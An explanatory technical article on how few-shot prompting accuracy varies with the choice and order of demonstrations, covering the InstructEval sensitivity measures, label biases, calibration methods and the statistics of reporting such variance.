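# Selectional and permutational variance: measuring how few-shot prompting results depend on the choice and order of examples

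## What changes when the examples in a prompt are replaced or reordered?

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by placing a few solved examples before the question. The model processes the examples and the question as one piece of text and continues it with an answer. Its accuracy depends partly on which examples the prompt contains and on their order. Selectional variance measures how much accuracy changes when a researcher replaces the examples, and permutational variance measures how much it changes when the researcher reorders the same examples. *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced both measures, under the names selectional sensitivity and permutational sensitivity, in a comparison of seven ways of choosing instructions for a model.

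### The parts of a few-shot prompt

A prompt is the whole text that goes into the model. Here is a short one for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a piece of writing is favourable or not:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot goes nowhere.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
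Sentiment: Negative

Review: A small, perfect film.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. The three reviews with answers are the demonstrations, and the last review, which has no answer, is the test question. The rest is the format, which consists of the words "Review" and "Sentiment", the colons and line breaks, and the choice of "Positive" rather than, say, "good" as an answer word. A researcher can get the model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. For open-ended questions, the researcher lets the model write an answer and checks it against the correct one.

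A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which stay the same while it processes a prompt containing examples. Fine-tuning, the older way of fitting a model to a new task, adjusts the weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples, typically 10 to 100 of them, into the prompt. They called this the few-shot setting, as opposed to one-shot (a single example) and zero-shot (an instruction and no examples). The general name for the ability is in-context learning. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how the choice of examples affects in-context learning, call this the most common and descriptive name, and note that "few-shot prompting" can also refer to a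 kind of fine-tuning.

When a model's weights are fixed, the prompt alone determines which task it performs. The same model can classify film reviews with one prompt and translate French with the next. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) counted this as a practical advantage, since a user can get a new model immediately by changing the prompt. But replacing even one demonstration also creates, in effect, a slightly different classifier, which can change the test score. In the same paper, reordering four demonstrations was enough to raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 on a sentiment task from 54.3% to 93.4%.

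### One score and the prompts behind it

Some notation makes it easier to say what is changing. Let S be the demonstration set, meaning the k demonstrations in one prompt regardless of their order, and let π be the ordering in which they appear. Then

A(S, π) = (number of test questions the model answers correctly) ÷ n

where n is the number of questions in the test set. The same demonstrations in the same order go in front of every test question, and only the question at the end changes. One such evaluation, a single set in a single ordering over the whole test set, is a draw.

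*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same notation, Acc(S, π | D_test), with 500 questions in D_test. Because S₁ and S₂ can contain different examples, the paper has to define what it means for them to be in the same order. It gives every set a default order (alphabetical, and for classification tasks grouped by label first) and uses π for a particular reshuffling of that default.

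The notation also gives each prompt a single fixed accuracy, which is correct only if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Many systems choose words partly at random. Zhao and colleagues removed this randomness by taking the most likely word at every step. When researchers leave it in, testing the same examples in the same order twice can give two different accuracies, so A(S, π) has to mean the average over many runs.

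Some few-shot scores are a kind of average over many example sets, rather than A(S, π) for a single set and order. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues picked new random demonstrations for each test question, so a test of 1,000 questions used about 1,000 different sets. Averaging makes the score steadier, but we can't recover from it how much accuracy differs between sets, which is what matters to a user who will write one prompt and keep it.

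How many prompts does one score stand for? Ajith and colleagues used six demonstrations. Six demonstrations can stand in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orderings. Suppose they come from a pool of 1,000 labelled examples, which is not a large pool. The number of different sets of six is then

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995) ÷ 720 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

and since each of those sets has 720 orderings, there are about 10¹⁸ distinct prompts, all with the same instruction, the same format and the same test question. A researcher who reports one draw has tried one of them.

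Even for a single set of demonstrations, the number of possible orderings soon becomes too large to test in full. Four demonstrations have 24 orderings, and the experiments in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) include a test of all 24. Ten demonstrations have 3,628,800, which the same paper describes as impractical to test exhaustively. Testing all 720 orderings of one set of six on 500 questions would require 360,000 answers from the model. Researchers therefore sample, as Ajith and colleagues did with 16 random choices for each of their two measures, and Li and colleagues did with ten sets in ten orderings each.

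How widely accuracy varies across the 10¹⁸ possible prompts matters more than their number. If they all gave nearly the same accuracy, testing one would be enough. A modest random sample can give a fair idea of the spread, however many prompts there are.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose a researcher takes five random draws and gets accuracies of 62, 70, 71, 75 and 82 per cent (invented figures). The mean is 360 ÷ 5 = 72 per cent.

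The variance measures how far the draws lie from that mean. The differences are −10, −2, −1, 3 and 10. Squaring them, so that the negative ones do not cancel the positive ones, gives 100, 4, 1, 9 and 100, which add up to 214. For m draws A₁ to A_m with mean Ā, the sample variance is

s² = [(A₁ − Ā)² + … + (A_m − Ā)²] ÷ (m − 1)

or here 214 ÷ 4 = 53.5. The divisor is 4 and not 5 because the mean comes from the same five numbers and therefore sits closer to them than the true mean over all possible draws would. Dividing by five would, on average, understate the variance.

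A variance of 53.5 is in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret, so researchers usually report selectional and permutational variance as the square root, or standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is √53.5 ≈ 7.3 percentage points, which means that a typical draw lands roughly seven points above or below the mean. This invented example has an unusually large spread. Li and colleagues found standard deviations that averaged about two points, both for changing the set and for changing the order, using models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters (weights) and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

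The standard error estimates how far the mean of 72 is likely to be from the mean over all possible draws. For independent draws, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws, 7.3 ÷ √5 ≈ 3.3 points. With 54 draws and the same scatter, it would fall to about one point. More draws would not shrink the standard deviation, because the fifty-fifth draw is as likely as the first to land seven points from the mean.

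People confuse standard deviation with standard error, sometimes deliberately. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives a medical example in which 36 people have a mean blood sugar of 106 with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30 ÷ √36 = 5. Both figures are correct, but "106 ± 5" suggests that the people have very similar blood sugar levels. Habibzadeh, a medical editor, complains that many authors report the smaller number to make their data look less variable. Machine learning has the same problem. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires it to be clear which of the two an error bar represents and which source of variation it captures.

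That second requirement matters for few-shot results because a standard error can be taken over more than one thing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger stock of possible questions. If answers are simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *a* over *n* independent questions is then √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*). At 72% accuracy, that is 2.0 points on 500 questions and 0.6 on 5,000. This standard error measures how much the same prompt's accuracy would vary across other sets of similar questions, but not how much accuracy would vary across prompts. Even with enough test questions to make it very small, a different set of demonstrations may still give an accuracy several points away.

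Most prompting papers propose a method, such as a program that writes the instruction or picks the examples, and report its gain over a baseline. That gain is hard to interpret when a paper has only one draw per method. If a baseline scores 71% and a new method 75%, the gain is four points, but 71 and 75 are also two of the five invented draws above, which differed only in their demonstrations or the order of them. Nine of the ten possible pairs of those draws differ by four points or more. If real draws scatter like that, a four-point gain from one draw on each side is about what chance would produce, and another draw could as easily have put the baseline ahead. If they scatter by half a point, a four-point gain is large. One score per method doesn't show which case holds, and a standard deviation can't be computed from a single draw because m − 1 is then zero.

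Miller complains that researchers commonly report evaluations with a "highest number is best" mentality, putting the top score in bold without testing whether its lead is significant. This is riskier than it looks with few-shot prompts, because the top score may come from a lucky choice of examples.

### Wording, format and answer options

A few-shot score can also change when the researcher rewords the instruction, changes the prompt's format, reorders the answer options in a multiple-choice question, or extracts the answer from the output differently. These effects are separate from selectional and permutational variance, which come only from the choice and order of examples, though the literature often groups them all under "prompt sensitivity".

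Changing only the format of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the demonstrations fixed and changed only the character between them, trying 30 characters such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18.3 to 29.4 points for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. These gaps are ranges, and a range is always larger than the standard deviation of the same data. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's accuracy across the separators was 8.8 points. A 45-point range for format is therefore not directly comparable to a two-point standard deviation for example order.

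Researchers use "permutation" for both the order of answer options and the order of demonstrations, so the two are easy to confuse. Shuffling the options changes which answer is labelled A within the question, and it can be done without any demonstrations in the prompt. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions without demonstrations, using 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, all of a kind in normal use. The accuracy of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31% to 89%, and neither the choice nor the order of examples can have contributed to that range. The scoring method had the largest effect. For instance, it matters whether the researcher reads the answer from the text the model writes or takes the option to which the model gives the highest likelihood.

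In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion about prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work to crude scoring, such as rigid matching that marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it differently. Scoring could also distort a study of demonstrations if only some examples happen to lead the model to answer in a form that the scorer recognises.

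To measure the effect of demonstrations, a researcher has to keep the instruction, format, option order and scoring the same from draw to draw. For each task, Ajith and colleagues used the same template with every instruction they tested. A different template might give a larger or smaller spread, but it would probably not eliminate it. When Zhao and colleagues tried different formats on the sentiment task, some were better than others on average, but accuracy still varied widely between sets of examples under every format.

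## Why does accuracy depend on the examples and their order?

Researchers first measured these effects in detail in 2021, in two studies that used OpenAI's GPT models and short film reviews. Most later work on the causes builds on these studies.

### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four examples from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, about half of them positive and half negative. They tested the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on all 24 orderings of each set, or 240 prompts in total. The rise from 54.3% to 93.4% mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. The worst ordering was barely better than giving the same answer every time, which would score about 50%, while the best came close to the leading systems of the time. Order could matter even with two examples. The model scored 88.5% with a negative review first and a positive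 one second, but 51.3% with the two swapped. Order mattered at least as much as the choice of examples, which surprised the researchers because the order of training examples usually gets little attention in ordinary machine learning.

An ordering that works well for one model can work poorly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orderings of the same four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. They compared the models' rankings of the orderings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. One ordering scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest.

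The correlation of 0.05 is only weak evidence that the two rankings are unrelated. With 24 orderings, unrelated rankings will often give a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, so a weak relation could easily have gone unnoticed. The 175-billion model's accuracy on SST-2 also had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points in the paper's main results, so the orderings were nearly tied and their ranking means little. The fall from 88.7% to 51.6% is much harder to explain by chance.

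Lu and colleagues also compared just the six possible label patterns, such as two positive reviews followed by two negative ones. Patterns that worked well for one model did not transfer to others either, so a rule like "finish with a positive example" could help one model and harm another.

### Three biases towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases, each of which makes the model give some answers too often.

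Majority label bias is a model's tendency to repeat the most frequent answer among the demonstrations. With a single demonstration, GPT-3 often repeated its label, which on some tasks made accuracy lower than with no demonstrations. The bias also appeared in LAMA, a test in which the model completes factual statements such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

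Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones led the model to answer Negative far too often. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative one (P P P N), recency bias outweighed the majority, and nearly 90% of the answers were Negative. In LAMA, the model overused the answers of the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, and those of the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1 points.

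Common token bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are common in its training text. On DBPedia, a classification task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 chose a topic correlated with how often the topic's name appears on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

A bias of this kind can change the answers to many questions at once. In a task with two answers, suppose the model's score for question x is

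score(x) = e(x) + b(S, π)

where e(x) is the evidence in the question and b(S, π) is an offset that depends on the demonstration set S and its ordering π. The model answers Positive if the score is above zero. When a new ordering raises b, all the questions that were slightly below zero switch to Positive together. If the test set has equal numbers of each class and the model answers Positive to a fraction p of the questions, its accuracy has a ceiling, which Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write as

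0.5 + min(p, 1 − p)

With the P P P N prompt, p is a little over 0.1, so accuracy cannot be much above 60%, however well the model distinguishes good reviews from bad ones.

The formula is a simplification, but Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases typically amount to a simple shift. With one of their prompts, the model gave most reviews too high a probability of being positive. It still separated positive from negative reviews well, so requiring a probability of 68% before counting an answer as Positive, instead of the usual 50%, would have made it 94% accurate.

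Majority label bias adds only to selectional variance, because reordering a set doesn't change the number of examples with each label. Recency bias adds to permutational variance because it makes the offset depend on the order. Common token bias adds to neither on its own, because it depends on the answer words, which stay the same from draw to draw. It can still strengthen the effects of the other two, because if a model already favours Positive, a small additional bias towards that answer is enough to make the model give it every time.

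Randomly drawn examples usually include more of one label than the other. Four examples drawn from a large pool split evenly between two labels can have 16 equally likely label sequences, and only six contain two of each label. In the other ten, majority label bias can push the model toward the more common label.

Newer models still have this bias. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six open models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that were all labeled "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. Every model got 12% or less of the dog questions right. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B and found the right answer in nearly every case about two thirds of the way through, before later layers replaced it. A random draw from a pool split evenly between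 two labels gives eight identical labels less than 1% of the time, but this could happen much more often when a prompting method picks the examples most similar to the question.

Common token bias has held up less well, at least in its original form. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of answer words, such as "kind" and "cruel" in place of "positive" and "negative". Even when the two labels alternated, many combinations of model and word pair gave the same answer to almost every question. In 33 of 45 such cases, the model already favoured that word without any demonstrations. But where one word was clearly more common than the other, the model chose the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The answer words do affect the results, but probably not because of their frequency.

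### Correcting the offset

If the main problem is an offset, a researcher can estimate and remove it. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method called contextual calibration. They kept the demonstrations and replaced the test question with text with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "N/A" a 50% chance of being positive. With one prompt containing two examples, GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

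The method then divides the model's probability for each answer by the probability it gave that answer for "N/A". If the model considers a review 60% likely to be positive, Positive gets 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 and Negative gets 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to Negative. With two answers, this raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. In matrix form, the method multiplies the vector of probabilities by a diagonal matrix with entries 1 ÷ p_cf, where p_cf is each answer's probability for the content-free input. Zhao and colleagues averaged p_cf over three inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. The method needs no labelled data, but the researcher has to repeat the estimate for every new set or ordering of examples because the offset changes with them.

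The table gives some of the results as mean accuracy over five random sets of demonstrations, with the standard deviation in brackets. The AGNews task is to classify news by topic, and the TREC task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for.

| Task and GPT-3 size | Demonstrations | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
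| SST-2, 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| SST-2, 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0 (4.3) | 82.0 (5.5) |
| TREC, 175 billion | 8 | 45.6 (4.0) | 66.9 (6.5) |

Calibration raised mean accuracy by at least 20 points in all four rows but lowered the standard deviation in only two. Across all the tasks tested, it lowered the standard deviation in most cases. Before calibration, SST-2 with eight demonstrations had a standard deviation of only 4.3, but its mean accuracy was 54%, close to what a model scores by always giving the same answer, so accuracy had little room to vary.

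Lu and colleagues applied the same correction to every ordering of their examples on the largest GPT-2. Accuracy was much higher, but the variance between orderings remained high. This may be because "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the offset, or because some orderings make the model worse at telling the classes apart, which changing the offset cannot fix.

Guo and Yuan's results suggest that both happen, and that poor estimates are the more common problem. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of their 45 one-answer cases. They then tried batch calibration, which estimates the offset from the model's average score on the real test questions. This restored the balance between the two answers in all 45 cases, and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores still contained no information about the question. The experiment favored batch calibration, though, because the method needs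 the whole batch of test questions and works best when the classes are about equal in size, as they were here.

### Choosing an ordering without labels

Lu and colleagues looked for good orderings instead of correcting bad ones. A researcher with plenty of labelled data could test all 24 orderings, but few-shot prompting is meant for tasks with hardly any. Lu and colleagues noticed that most of the failing prompts led to very one-sided answers, and one-sidedness can be measured without knowing which answers are right.

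They first let the model continue writing after each of the 24 prompts, so that it invented new reviews with labels. They threw away the labels, which might be wrong, and pooled the reviews into a "probing set". Then they used each ordering in turn to classify the whole probing set. If p_v is the share of reviews that receive answer v, the score of an ordering is the entropy of these shares:

GlobalE = −Σ p_v log p_v

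With two answers and natural logarithms, an even split scores 0.69, a 90–10 split scores 0.33 and a single repeated answer scores 0. Lu and colleagues kept the four orderings with the highest scores. They also tried LocalE, which computes the entropy of the model's probabilities on each review and then averages these values. This gives lower scores to orderings that make the model overconfident.

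Across 11 classification tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the mean of all orderings, and LocalE by 9.6%. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, GlobalE raised accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8% and cut the standard deviation from 10.8 points to 3.9. Using the true labels to pick the four best orderings would have given 86.1%. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the same task stayed at 93.9% because there was little room to improve.

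A weakness of GlobalE is that a model answering at random would get nearly full marks. It also favours an even split of answers when the real classes are uneven, as in TREC, where using it lowered the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%. That it still works as well as it does is good evidence that the main problem with bad orderings in these models was one-sided answers.

### Processing from left to right

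The biases don't explain why order affects the model at all. Part of the reason is how GPT-type models process text. They build an internal representation of each token (a word or part of a word) by drawing on other tokens, a step called attention. A rule called the causal mask limits this to earlier tokens. The model therefore represents the first demonstration without any information from the others, and the fourth using information from the first three. Swapping the two changes both representations. The model also encodes each token's position, which gives it a second source of information about order.

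Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the effect of the mask by moving the passage in reading-comprehension questions from before the question and answer options to after them. Average accuracy fell by 14.7 points in 21 models with a causal mask, by 2.3 points in models that apply the mask only while writing the answer, and by almost nothing in BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask. This comparison is imperfect because the BERT-type models may have scored too low on these tests for their accuracy to fall much. Two interventions are more convincing. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5% when the passage stayed first but the researchers kept the model from using it when processing the options. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points when they put the passage last and repeated the options after it. The experiment moved the parts of a question rather than demonstrations, so it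 supports the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect on permutational variance.

Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, put five demonstrations into all 120 possible orderings and recorded the model's internal state just before it answered. Orderings with the same first demonstration produced similar states, as did orderings with the same last demonstration, though the similarity was usually weaker. To find the cause, the researchers trained small models with and without a causal mask. The start of the prompt had an unusually large influence only in models with the mask, while the influence of the end depended on both the mask and the method of encoding position.

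They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the representations of all later tokens converge on the first token's as the number of layers grows. With a causal mask, the first token's representation never depends on anything after it, so two prompts with the same first token end up in the same state. But the proof cannot fully explain why order matters, because orderings still share a first token if every demonstration begins with the word "Review", and the experiments with trained models are better evidence.

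A practical test in the same paper also suggests that the first demonstration is especially important. Pham and colleagues searched all 360 possible prompts containing four demonstrations from a pool of six for the one that produced the highest model confidence. With this method, Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 88.3% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 85.0% for random prompts. Searching only over the first demonstration and choosing the others at random gave 89.6%.

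Order can matter even without a causal mask. Three of Guo and Yuan's five models were diffusion models, which fill in missing words and can draw on text in both directions. One of them, LLaDA-8B-Base, gave the same answer to nearly every question on a safety task when the prompt grouped demonstrations by label. When the same demonstrations were shuffled, it leaned only moderately toward one answer.

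Zhao and colleagues measured models' answers and found that the end of the prompt mattered most, while Pham and colleagues measured internal states and found a stronger effect at the start. Models also differ, and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some models favoured the start of their input and others the end. This preference also depended on the length of the text.

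Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found two opposing effects in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" and switched off groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. About 90 heads find demonstrations of the same class as the question and copy their labels. These heads have a recency bias, giving the last demonstration roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. Another two dozen heads work against the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model favoured whichever label came last.

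With all the heads working, the two effects cancelled out on average. Reordering 12 demonstrations left the mean preference for the right label unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. A model can therefore have no recency bias on average and still be sensitive to order. This sensitivity affects accuracy over a whole test set more when an ordering shifts most questions in the same direction, because many of the shifts cancel out if they differ from question to question.

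### The content of the examples

Choosing different examples also affects accuracy through their content, not just their labels and positions. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used tasks that a model can solve only by working out a rule from the demonstrations, such as which arithmetic operation they all use. Making a single demonstration follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, depending on the model, the task and the position of the error. When the error changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. A few mislabelled examples in a pool could therefore add to selectional variance, since only some draws would include them.

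Correct examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of film reviews, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise, and updated the labels to match, so the examples were still correct. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 96.4% with 32 unedited examples and 56.9% with 32 edited ones. The newer Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, while the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models hardly changed.

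Qiu and colleagues tested whether any odd text would have the same effect by replacing the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". These did much less harm. They conclude that the model picks up more than the task from the demonstrations, including what kind of input is likely and which features matter. After many reviews in which "can't" reverses the meaning, the model may classify an ordinary review as negative because it contains praise. A random draw from an ordinary pool would rarely contain so many examples of one unusual type, but smaller differences of this kind between draws could still contribute to selectional variance.

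The effect of the edited reviews also depended on their position in the prompt. With 24 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B scored 81.1% when the edited ones came first and 77.6% when they came last, nearest the question. Llama-3.1-8B did better when they came last, scoring 97.1% compared with 83.4% when they came first. An ordering that reduces the harm from unhelpful examples for one model can thus increase it for another, much as Lu and colleagues found with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

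## How are the two measures defined and computed?

Ajith and colleagues compared methods of writing the instruction at the top of a prompt. They measured how accurate each method's instructions were and how much that accuracy depended on the demonstrations, because a user would prefer an instruction that works with any reasonable demonstrations in any order. Each sensitivity score therefore describes one instruction, used with one model on one task.

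### The procedure

1. Choose a task t, a model m and an instruction i, and keep the prompt template the same throughout.
2. Draw 16 demonstration sets, S₁ to S₁₆, at random. Each contains six examples from the task's training data.
3. Measure the model's accuracy with each set. Selectional sensitivity is the standard deviation (SD) of the 16 results: σ_sel(t, m, i) = SD[A(S₁), …, A(S₁₆)].
4. Keep one demonstration set S and show it in 16 random orderings, π₁ to π₁₆. Permutational sensitivity is the standard deviation of these results: σ_perm(t, m, i) = SD[A(S, π₁), …, A(S, π₁₆)].
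5. Average each measure over the 13 models: σ̄(t, i) = [σ(t, 1, i) + … + σ(t, 13, i)] ÷ 13.
6. Run each instruction-writing method with five random seeds (starting points for its random choices) and average the scores of the five resulting instructions.

The formula in step 3 has no symbol for the ordering because the published definition doesn't specify one.

A diagram by Ajith and colleagues illustrates the two changes with three demonstrations. For selectional sensitivity, demonstrations 4, 5 and 6 replace 1, 2 and 3. For permutational sensitivity, the original three appear in the order 3, 1, 2.

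The average in step 5 doesn't show how much the models differ. A value of 6.7 points could come from 13 models that each vary by 6.7 points, or from three that vary by 18 and ten that vary by 3.3. When the models' standard deviations differ, their average is also lower than the square root of the average variance, so squaring a published average underestimates the average variance. For example, standard deviations of 2 and 10 points average 6, but the corresponding variances, 4 and 100, average 52, which has a square root of 7.2.

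### Seven methods, 13 models and nine tasks

Two of the seven methods need no knowledge of the task. The null instruction is an empty string, so the prompt contains only demonstrations and the test question. A generic instruction is a phrase such as "Solve the following task:".

Two more methods provide ordinary descriptions of the task. One uses PromptSource, a public collection of handwritten templates for more than 170 datasets. For the other, called "ad hoc", Ajith and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 40 paraphrases of PromptSource instructions and picked some at random, to imitate a user who writes an instruction on the spot.

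The last three are automatic. Low Perplexity searches a large pool of paraphrases and picks the one whose wording is most predictable to the model. APE prompts a language model to work out candidate instructions from a few solved examples, then refines them by testing them on a small set of other examples. RLPrompt searches for useful strings of words by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. The strings don't have to make sense to a person. For example, one of its instructions for classifying news was "Tools undergradCam firmwareCam".

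The 13 models came from four openly available families (BLOOM, GPT Neo, LLaMA and OPT) and had between 1.1 and 20 billion parameters. All date from 2023 or earlier. Five of the nine tasks were classification, two were multiple choice and two asked for a written answer to a factual question. Ajith and colleagues looked for tasks that were hard for these models but on which the models could still do better than chance. The researchers didn't run RLPrompt on the two written-answer tasks because the algorithm doesn't apply directly to them.

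That leaves 61 combinations of method and task. With 13 models, five instructions per method and 32 draws per instruction, there are up to about 127,000 separate accuracies to compute, each over a whole test set. The computation needed for extra draws is probably one reason why each measure used 16 draws rather than, say, 100.

### The sensitivity results

The table gives the lowest and highest average sensitivity among the methods on each task, in percentage points. The last column shows the method with the highest few-shot accuracy and how far it exceeded the methods' average accuracy, as a percentage of that average.

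| Task | Selectional | Permutational | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 6.7–7.4 | 6.0–6.3 | Generic, 5.16% |
| ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 2.2–3.0 | 2.0–2.4 | Low Perplexity, 0.31% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 4.6–4.9 | 3.5–3.9 | Null, 0.87% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.3–5.7 | 4.1–4.9 | Ad hoc, 0.60% |
| Emotion (feelings expressed in tweets) | 6.3–7.0 | 4.3–5.6 | Null, 5.89% |
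| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 2.4–2.5 | 1.1–1.2 | RLPrompt, 0.27% |
| CosmosQA (multiple-choice reading comprehension) | 8.1–8.3 | 1.7–1.9 | Null, 1.33% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 2.6–2.7 | 1.3–1.5 | Null, 0.45% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 2.2–2.4 | 1.2–1.3 | PromptSource, 0.61% |

Selectional sensitivity depended far more on the task than on the method. Its average ranged from about 2 points on ANLI and NQ-Open to more than 8 on CosmosQA, but on any one task the methods differed by less than a point. Ajith and colleagues found this unsurprising, since none of the methods is designed to make a prompt less sensitive. A user looking for instructions that work with any examples would have little reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

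Permutational sensitivity on Emotion varied more than the rest. It was 4.3 to 4.4 points for PromptSource, ad hoc and Low Perplexity instructions, compared with 5.1 to 5.6 for the other four methods. But those three were also the least accurate on that task, at 4 to 7% below average, so their lower sensitivity was little reason to use them.

In 60 of the 61 combinations, selectional sensitivity was higher than permutational sensitivity. The exception was Low Perplexity on ANLI, with 2.17 points for selection and 2.24 for order. The gap depended heavily on the task, with the two measures nearly equal on AG News but the selectional value almost five times as large on CosmosQA. Researchers therefore can't safely estimate one measure from the other on a new task.

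### Accuracy and mean relative gain

The last column of the table uses a measure called mean relative gain. Ajith and colleagues needed a way to combine results from models whose accuracies were very different. For each model and task, they took the accuracy x of one instruction and the mean accuracy μ of all the instructions, and computed

relative gain = 100 × (x − μ) ÷ μ

They then averaged the relative gain over the models. An instruction with a mean relative gain of 5% on a task was, on average, 5% more accurate than the typical instruction. The gain is a percentage of the mean accuracy, so if the mean is 40%, a relative gain of 5% is two percentage points.

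Mean relative gain can rank instructions differently from average accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruction A scores 33% on a small model and 78% on a large one, and instruction B scores 30% and 82%. B has the higher average accuracy, 56% against 55.5%. The small model's mean is 31.5%, so A's relative gain there is 4.8%. The large model's mean is 80%, so A's relative gain there is −2.5%. A's mean relative gain is therefore 1.1% and B's is −1.1%, so A ranks higher on this measure. The measure gives extra weight to differences on models with low accuracy, which some users may not want.

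Ajith and colleagues considered two established alternatives. HELM, a large benchmark, uses win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A win rate doesn't show how large the winner's lead was. BIG-bench, another benchmark, rescales every score so that 0 means poor performance and 100 means excellent performance. Using this method would have required experts to decide what counts as poor and excellent for every combination of model size, task and measure.

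For the two sensitivities, they used the simple average in step 5 instead of mean relative gain. They reasoned that a standard deviation is already a secondary quantity, and a percentage gain in one is hard to interpret. A percentage gain would also treat a fall from 1 point to 0.5 the same as a fall from 10 points to 5, although only the second would make much difference to a user. They added that the standard deviations varied little between methods, so a more elaborate calculation was less necessary. The drawback is that the models with the largest spreads dominate the average.

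The simplest methods did well on accuracy. In few-shot use, the null instruction had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks, and a generic instruction did on another. The three automatic methods had the highest accuracy on two tasks between them, and APE's instructions were 15% less accurate than average on AG News. When Ajith and colleagues added misspellings and similar errors to the test questions, null or generic instructions had the highest accuracy on six tasks.

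Without demonstrations, the ranking of methods changed. PromptSource instructions did best on six tasks and the null instruction on three, while the automatic methods did best on none. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, PromptSource instructions were 17% and 22% more accurate than average. Ajith and colleagues infer that a model learns what the task is mostly from the demonstrations if it has any, and otherwise from the instruction. They suggest that leaving out the instruction may work best for few-shot prompts with models of this size.

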